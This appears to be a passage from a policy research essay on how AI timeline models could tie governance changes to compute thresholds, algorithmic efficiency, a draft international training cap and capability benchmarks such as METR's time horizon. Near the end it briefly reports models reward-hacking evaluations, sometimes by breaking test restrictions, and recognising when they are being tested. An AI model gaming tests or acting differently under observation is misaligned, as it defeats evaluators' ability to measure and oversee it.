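Kumar and Manning's forecast supports the later date, since even its 95th percentile has no model above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. But the hardware for an earlier run may already exist. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the equivalent of 1.5 million of them running at 40% of that speed would complete 10^28 FLOP in a little over six months. Two months might be enough by the end of 2027, when Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 4.7 × 10^27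 FLOP.

A company might not devote its largest site to one training run. Developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

In the last few years, developers have not always trained their next model with more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier to widespread disappointment. A modeller therefore has to decide whether M is the largest run so far or the compute behind the most capable model. The compute behind the most capable model can fall while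 capability rises, whereas the largest run can never fall but may belong to a model that few people use.

If a developer crosses 10^28, the public may not find out. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although developers had since released several generations of stronger models. Grok 4 probably holds the record because xAI disclosed more than its rivals. Even 10^27 may be hard to verify. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach that level before June 2027, and states in its background notes that exact figures are often proprietary.

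Outsiders can observe hardware more easily than training runs. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute available to five leading developers. These totals give an upper bound on the size of a training run, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a company has used its chips for one large run, many small ones or answering customers' questions.

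### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds like those in the EU and US are likely to fail. Her first reason is that the relationship between compute and performance is unstable. On one public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters improved from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Better data, training techniques and architectures give developers more capability for the same compute. Some of this evidence is indirect because it compares parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

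Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws describe how a model gets better at predicting text as its training compute grows. Performance on particular tasks is often more erratic, and researchers frequently fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities are more predictable, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But regulators need predictions far beyond the existing data. Hooker also finds no justification in any of the policies for setting thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26.

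Even a well-placed threshold would be easy to avoid if the counting rules were vague. Some models send each input through only part of their network, and Hooker notes that the policies do not say whether to count the compute for all the parts. The policies are also unclear about products that combine several models. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total.

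Hooker concludes that a fixed threshold is unsuitable for AI. Fixed thresholds suit quantities such as birth weight, whose distribution hardly changes from year to year. She would have regulators examine the top 5–10% of AI models, ranked on an index of several risk measures. Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes a score with 13 components, in which training compute makes up only 7% of the total. Such a score would be hard to use in a timeline model because experts would have to judge components such as deceptiveness, and there is no long record of past scores to extrapolate.

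Heim and Koessler accept many of Hooker's technical points. Compute correlates imperfectly with how well a model predicts text, which correlates imperfectly with its capabilities, which correlate imperfectly with risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which is to be an initial filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look and triggers fairly light duties, such as notification and testing. Test results should then determine which safety measures a developer must take. If the filter catches a harmless model, the main downside is some unnecessary testing.

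The two sides disagree most about the dangerous models a filter would miss. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defends the filter because the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but it is still well above a 10^25 threshold if Epoch is roughly right about its scale. A small specialised model could fall below the threshold, and Heim and Koessler would leave some of that risk to other laws.

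Their defence is persuasive for regulation but does not extend to gates in a timeline model. A regulator can accept a filter that catches many harmless models because a second test follows. A gate has to indicate when governments will start to behave differently, and no later test corrects it if it opens too early.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at use time

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, the initial run in which a model learns from a large body of data. The fine-tuning that followed usually added about 1% to the total, so leaving it out made little difference. The EU AI Act's recitals instead count the compute used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release.

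Whether to count all training compute or only pretraining matters more now that developers have expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI suggested that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If so, counting only pretraining would halve the total and, at fivefold annual growth, delay reaching a 10^28 FLOP gate by five months. The relationship between compute and ability also becomes less certain, because the scaling laws used to justify compute thresholds describe pretraining.

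Compute spent after training is a bigger problem. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with Grok 4's compute could match one trained with 10^28 FLOP that lacked the improvements. The gate would then stay closed even though a model already had the capability it was meant to detect.

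*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole strategy of regulating models by training compute, because users could make a model below the threshold perform as well as those above it by using more compute on each task. This has limits, since an older model such as GPT-4 may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more compute. But counting use-time compute toward the threshold would create a new problem, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how each used it.

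*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can also carry the gains over into smaller models, by using a large model's outputs to train a small one that has comparable abilities but needs far less training compute. A modeller who wants to keep a physical measure could gate on a developer's total computing capacity, which covers training, experiments and use. This would remove the need to classify each operation, but the gate would also respond to commercial demand. A company that doubled its chips to serve more customers would move closer to the threshold without building a more capable model.

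## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A gate on physical compute does not capture improvements in how developers use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Such costs fall both because hardware gets cheaper and because methods improve.

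Algorithmic efficiency covers only the methods, and modellers measure it relative to a base year. If a model took 10^25 FLOP in the base year and an equally good one now takes 2.5 × 10^24, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute combines this with the size of the training run:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

where C(t) is training compute and A(t) is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the base year. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods four times as efficient has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26, because a developer using base-year methods would need that much to match it. Growth rates multiply too. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

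A gate on effective compute (E) accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs. Its drawback is that nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency (A) directly, whereas inspectors can count chips.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

The simplest way to estimate A(t) is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute successive models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. They also combined this result with the growth in training compute to produce an early estimate of effective compute, but cautioned that image recognition might not be typical of AI as a whole.

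How much AI progress is attributed to better methods rather than more compute depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that methods look less important when the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute. When the target is hard, methods seem to explain almost all of the gain, because early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

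Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and L₀ is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. To add progress over time, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow each year:

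N_eff = N × exp(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year and Y₀ is the base year. Each year, better methods make a model perform as if it were exp(p) times as large and had been trained on exp(q) times as much data. Because training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data (N × D), efficiency grows by a factor of exp(p + q) a year. The fitted values of p and q imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold efficiency gain each year.

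### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The 3x figure covers pretraining up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes similar estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year in 2025, and an analysis of the falling price of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, gave about 3x. The price analysis is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the price users pay to run a model can fall without any change in the cost of training one.

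More recent estimates of efficiency gains tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no improvement in methods) to 50x.

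The range is wide because the data are thin and the statistical assumptions are doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" progress a misleading name.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, a 16- to 60-fold yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pretraining, and uses a trend line fitted through the models that needed the least compute for their ability.

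This rate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the resources needed to reproduce an existing model's ability decline. Frontier progress is how much more the leading developer can do with the same compute each year because of new methods. The two rates would be equal if every improvement worked equally well at every scale and reached every developer at once. In practice, followers have the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, and they can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs.

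Catch-up estimates may also be too high. Developers can tune later models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models tend to use more compute for each answer, which can replace some training compute. A commenter in the online discussion of MIRI's estimate thought it overstated catch-up progress for several reasons, but found a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of a given benchmark score plausible.

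### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates give efficiency a single growth rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. To explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, they trained small language models with and without certain innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9x gain over an older design called the LSTM, although multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7x. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100x.

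Much of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching to an early form of transformer is 352x. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another 3.7x. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

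The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. The total is also sensitive to how LSTMs scale, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers introduced after 2023. The original 22,000x estimate is uncertain too, because developers with more compute often had better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for such correlations could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

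Their results also show that the growth rate depends on the reference model. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each input, become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs as training runs grow. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x, so efficiency measured against that reference does not grow. A modeller who ties scenarios to effective compute therefore needs to fix a reference method as well as a base year.

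### The time to reach a gate

Suppose a gate opens when effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's highest level. If compute grows by a factor of c a year and efficiency by a factor of a, the gate opens after

t = ln(1,000) / ln(c × a)

The table uses fivefold growth in compute. Its last column assumes that governments sign a treaty with a hazard rate of 0.3 per year once the gate opens.

| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to gate | Chance of a treaty within five years |
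|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5x | 4.3 | 19% |
| 3x | 15x | 2.6 | 52% |
| 6x | 30x | 2.0 | 59% |
| 60x | 300x | 1.2 | 68% |

Leaving out efficiency gains is a much bigger error than assuming 3x when the true rate is 6x. Going from no gain to 3x brings the gate forward by 1.7 years, and doubling the rate to 6x brings it forward by only another half a year. Across Epoch AI's full range of 1x to 50x, the gate goes from 4.3 years away to 1.3.

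The 60x row is unsuitable as a forecast because it applies a catch-up rate to the frontier, where developers are working towards abilities that no model has yet. If the frontier rate were 3x to 6x, a modeller who used MIRI's figure would open the gate about a year too early.

Uncertainty about efficiency also makes it hard to tell when a developer has crossed the gate. After two years, a forecaster who thinks efficiency grows 3x a year will put A at 9, and one who thinks it grows 6x a year will put it at 36. Even if they agree on the size of every training run, their estimates of effective compute will differ by a factor of four.

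Gundlach and colleagues' finding complicates the formula because C and A may not grow independently. As an extreme case, suppose efficiency grows 3x a year only because training runs get larger. If compute growth then slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, efficiency growth would fall to about 1.9x. The gate would open after 4.5 years, compared with 3.4 if efficiency had kept growing at 3x. A model that treats compute and efficiency as independent would understate the effect of a chip shortage or a law that limits compute.

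### The first developer and the many

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs, whether the savings come from hardware or methods. More actors can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and each actor can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). They illustrate this with a large investor at the frontier, a company with a smaller budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group. The large investor reaches a new ability first, and the others reach it as training becomes cheaper. By then, the same improvements have usually let the large investor train a more capable model.

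A gate triggered by the first developer to reach a capability depends on the performance effect. It suits scenarios in which a state takes over the leading project or humans lose control of AI, since a single system could cause either. The modeller should use the largest effective compute of any developer and a frontier rate of efficiency growth.

A gate tied to what many actors can do depends on the access effect. It suits political changes that respond to the spread of a dangerous ability, such as emergency controls after small groups learn to build weapons with AI. It can also serve as a deadline for a treaty that relies on inspecting large data centres, because inspections become less useful once much smaller facilities are enough to develop the same ability.

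This gate should use the catch-up rate. Suppose an actor has a fixed budget, a thousandth the size of the leader's, and the computing it can buy per dollar doubles every two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the actor can match the leader's present ability after 4.8 years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the actor can do so after 1.6 years.

The gap between the two gates is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Pilz and colleagues note that their illustration holds each actor's spending constant, but large investors have increased their spending much faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. If a leader instead publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets its abilities at once, and the gate on the many could open almost as soon as the gate on the first developer.

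The leader's advantage can also disappear if extra performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left little to gain from a better model. Smaller actors can then catch up with less compute. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, watching only the largest developers becomes less effective over time.

### A fixed cap on training

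The access effect is a problem for any treaty that limits training to a fixed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a treaty at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models, but new training would have to follow these rules:

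| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including further training of existing models | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved techniques |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Linked chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

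The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The main cap is below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and argues that this is a reason to set the cap low. It also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, a training run at the cap would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods.

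If research continued, efficiency gains would keep making the cap less effective. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the draft allows. A model trained at the cap could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years if efficiency grew 3x a year, 3.5 years at 6x, and 1.5 years at 60x. The catch-up rate is appropriate here because Grok 4's abilities already exist.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the coalition would have to divide its limits by three every year to keep a given ability out of reach. The ban's threshold would fall to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years, and the 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible.

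The draft therefore lets the coalition change the thresholds. The coalition's technical body would test newly trained models to see what a given amount of compute can achieve, and propose new thresholds. The United States and China could each veto a change. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The agreement would be reviewed every three years. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, a cap left unchanged between reviews would end up allowing 27 times as much effective compute. Modellers should therefore treat each reduction in the cap as depending on a new agreement between two rival governments.

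### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research that raises A. The restrictions cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would divide this work into controlled research, which it monitors, and banned research. It would also keep the list of techniques that developers may use in larger training runs. To check compliance, the coalition could interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough to make these checks feasible.

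Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system needs 10^28 FLOP of effective compute, measured with the methods in use when the agreement starts. If training is capped at 10^24 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 10,000-fold to reach that level. That takes 8.4 years if efficiency grows 3x a year and about 50 years if it grows 1.2x a year. Lowering the cap tenfold would add only 2.1 years at the faster rate. A halt lasting decades therefore depends much more on slowing research than on the exact compute cap.

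A steady trend would at least give the coalition time to react. Scher and colleagues worry more about a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the reduction much higher, at a factor of about 77 for the amounts of compute in use in 2017. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods, in which case the cap would offer little protection.

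### Objections to the draft

MIRI's *Summary* responds to the objection that governments lack the political will for a halt. It argues that political will for a policy is often missing until that suddenly changes, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support. It also describes a gradual path in which the two countries first share information and give notice of large training runs, then negotiate verifiable limits. A timeline model could include these steps as separate regimes, but MIRI gives no probability for any of them.

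Another objection is that the limits are too strict for systems that nobody has shown to pose a catastrophic risk. MIRI itself does not think today's frontier models pose such a risk. It calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the cap, and at that speed they would need about 1,000 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. Larger unmonitored clusters might therefore seem safe. The case for the lower limit depends on how fast efficiency would grow despite the research ban, and on whether states could secretly combine several small clusters. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips.

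The research ban's potential harms make it harder to defend. It could slow AI safety research, some of which requires experiments on capable models. It would also give governments more power to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that states could abuse these powers. They argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, but this argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without the ban.

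The ban would also leave open some routes to higher capability. The list of approved techniques applies to training, so it does not cover better prompts or other ways of getting more from an existing model. Under the draft, the technical body would monitor such gains, but they would be hard to reverse for models whose parameters are already public.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the compute cap itself might slow research. If the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs, researchers limited to small ones may miss them, and the cap would erode more slowly than past trends imply. This protection would be weaker if, as Epoch AI suspects, most recent gains come from better data. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, but companies do similar work for many ordinary products, and inspectors would have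 to tell the two apart.

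## Benchmarks and capability evaluations as the measure

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency matter to governments mainly because of what the resulting systems can do. Evaluations measure this more directly, by giving a system a set of tasks and recording how many it completes. If two models have the same effective compute but only one can break into a company's network, a good evaluation can distinguish them. Evaluations also capture gains that training compute doesn't reflect, such as those from letting a model reason for longer when it is used.

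An evaluation covers only some tasks, and its result depends on how testers choose, run and score them. The result also comes later than a compute figure. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR lacks the capacity to test every notable model, so a gate that relies on its results may open late or miss a model.

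### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. The model being tested then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length.

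The formulas that METR (2026) gives in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* imply that the chance p of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and 24 minutes when β is 0.6.

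A modeller must choose a success rate for the gate. The 50% horizon suits dangers where one success is enough, since a hacker who fails can usually try again. A higher rate suits changes that depend on people leaving AI systems unsupervised. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

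The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Difficulty is based on how long the task takes people who are new to it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

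Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

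In November 2026, METR published a new version that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

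### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts a model's score on a benchmark as a logistic function of the difference. This works only if the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap enough to link them. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, and the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to METR's figure of 131. The index covers a wider range of abilities than the time horizon,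 but its points have no meaning outside the scale, so an official would find a score of 167 harder to picture than a task that takes a week.

### From score errors to date errors

If a measure doubles every T days, an interval from L to U corresponds to a range of dates that is

T × log₂(U/L)

days wide. METR's January 2026 interval for GPT-5, with 95% confidence, ran from 117 to 480 minutes. That is 2.04 doublings, or about 180 days at the 89-day doubling time and 267 days at the 131-day one.

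Suppose a scenario triggers a governance step once a model reaches a time horizon of eight hours. If GPT-5's true horizon was at the top of METR's confidence interval, the model reached that threshold on its release in August 2025. Assuming the faster doubling time, models reached it in November 2025 if GPT-5's true horizon matched METR's central estimate of 214 minutes, or in February 2026 if it was at the bottom of the interval.

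These figures predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Its software had been adding a penalty to the curve fit, and removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which delays a gate by 29 days at the faster rate and 42 days at the slower one. METR's interval for GPT-5 could not have accounted for this error. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, which captures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts.

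The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without treating these times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The public data cannot rule this out.

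The further away a gate is, the more its date depends on the growth rate of the time horizon relative to its current level. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, a gate at one working month (167 hours) was 2.1 doublings away. It would open in about April 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months and in June 2027 with one of 131 days, a difference of less than two months. If the estimate of Astra's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by more than four months in either direction. For a gate at one working year (2,000 hours), the choice of doubling time also moves the date by about four months.

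An error in the level of the measured horizons still does not change the time between two gates on the same scale. If the window for a treaty opens at a horizon of one working month and closes at one working year, it lasts about 13 months at the 3.6-month doubling time. With the earlier treaty hazard of 0.3 a year, the chance of a deal is 28% whether METR's horizons are right or all twice as high as they should be. This is a good reason to put both gates on one measure where that is politically possible.

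However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a trend fitted to recent models is less affected.

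### Saturation

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so once a model solves almost everything in the suite, the data show only that its horizon is long. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It could only describe the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as at least 16 hours.

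The uncertainty had grown quickly before then. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or 11 months at the 89-day rate. Opus 4.6 appeared to be well above the earlier trend, but nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was noisy. The number of tasks near a model's limit matters as much as the number at the top. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 the frontier moved through horizons of one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. A developer that happened to train its model on similar problems could have raised its measured horizon a lot.

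Other tests have lasted little longer. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Progress has also outpaced forecasts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a suite for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. In their median forecast, the suite's creators predicted that time horizons under this constraint could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra is already close to saturating the suite, and they can place its horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

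Saturation is a worse problem than ordinary noise for a late-stage transition because the transition's threshold probably lies above what the test can measure. A modeler using METR's old suite could not have concluded with any confidence that models had reached a 40-hour threshold, however capable the models became.

Longer tasks solve this for a while, but they are expensive. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumed in another study, one attempt at a month-long task costs about $25,000. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost nearly $4 million. Each attempt would also take a month, while the horizon doubles in less than four months.

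### Scoring and set-up

METR has to decide how to score "reward hacks", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Software and people look for hacks, and reviewers then change the scores where necessary. The estimated time horizon is lower if hacks count as failures than if they count as successes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. A gate set at 40 hours would be open under two of the rules but closed under the one that gives 11.3 hours.

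How to score cheating depends on the gate's purpose. A model that cheats on a programming task has not shown that it can replace a programmer, so a gate on automation should count the attempt as a failure. But if the model cheated by breaking out of the test's restrictions, an official worried about cyberattacks might count it as a success.

The software around the model can matter just as much. It gives the model tools, passes information between the model and the test, and manages the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A gate set at 90% would have opened only with the second version.

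The standard software is better for tracking a trend, because it tests every developer's model the same way. The higher score is better evidence of what a system can do when its developer tries hard, and loss of control depends on that ability. A gate therefore needs to specify the test set-up as well as a threshold. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, as thezvi reports of OpenAI's models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

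### Test tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few penalise mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Because a computer scores them, they also leave little room for judgement. METR itself lists these differences from real work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Witkin also objects that the people whose working times set the scale were a very small group drawn from METR's own circle.

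The November update tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI found a similar gap with tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

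Naam tries to measure the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real research work. Data from inside the companies suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference equals 18 months of progress, so a gate that depends on useful research work might open that much later than the benchmark suggests.

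Part of this difference comes from whose time is used as the unit. METR times people who are new to a task, while company staff know their own systems and may work up to ten times faster. If familiarity accounts for a factor of ten, the messiness of real work has to account for only a factor of three or four. Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimated from capability scores, not measured directly on the models.

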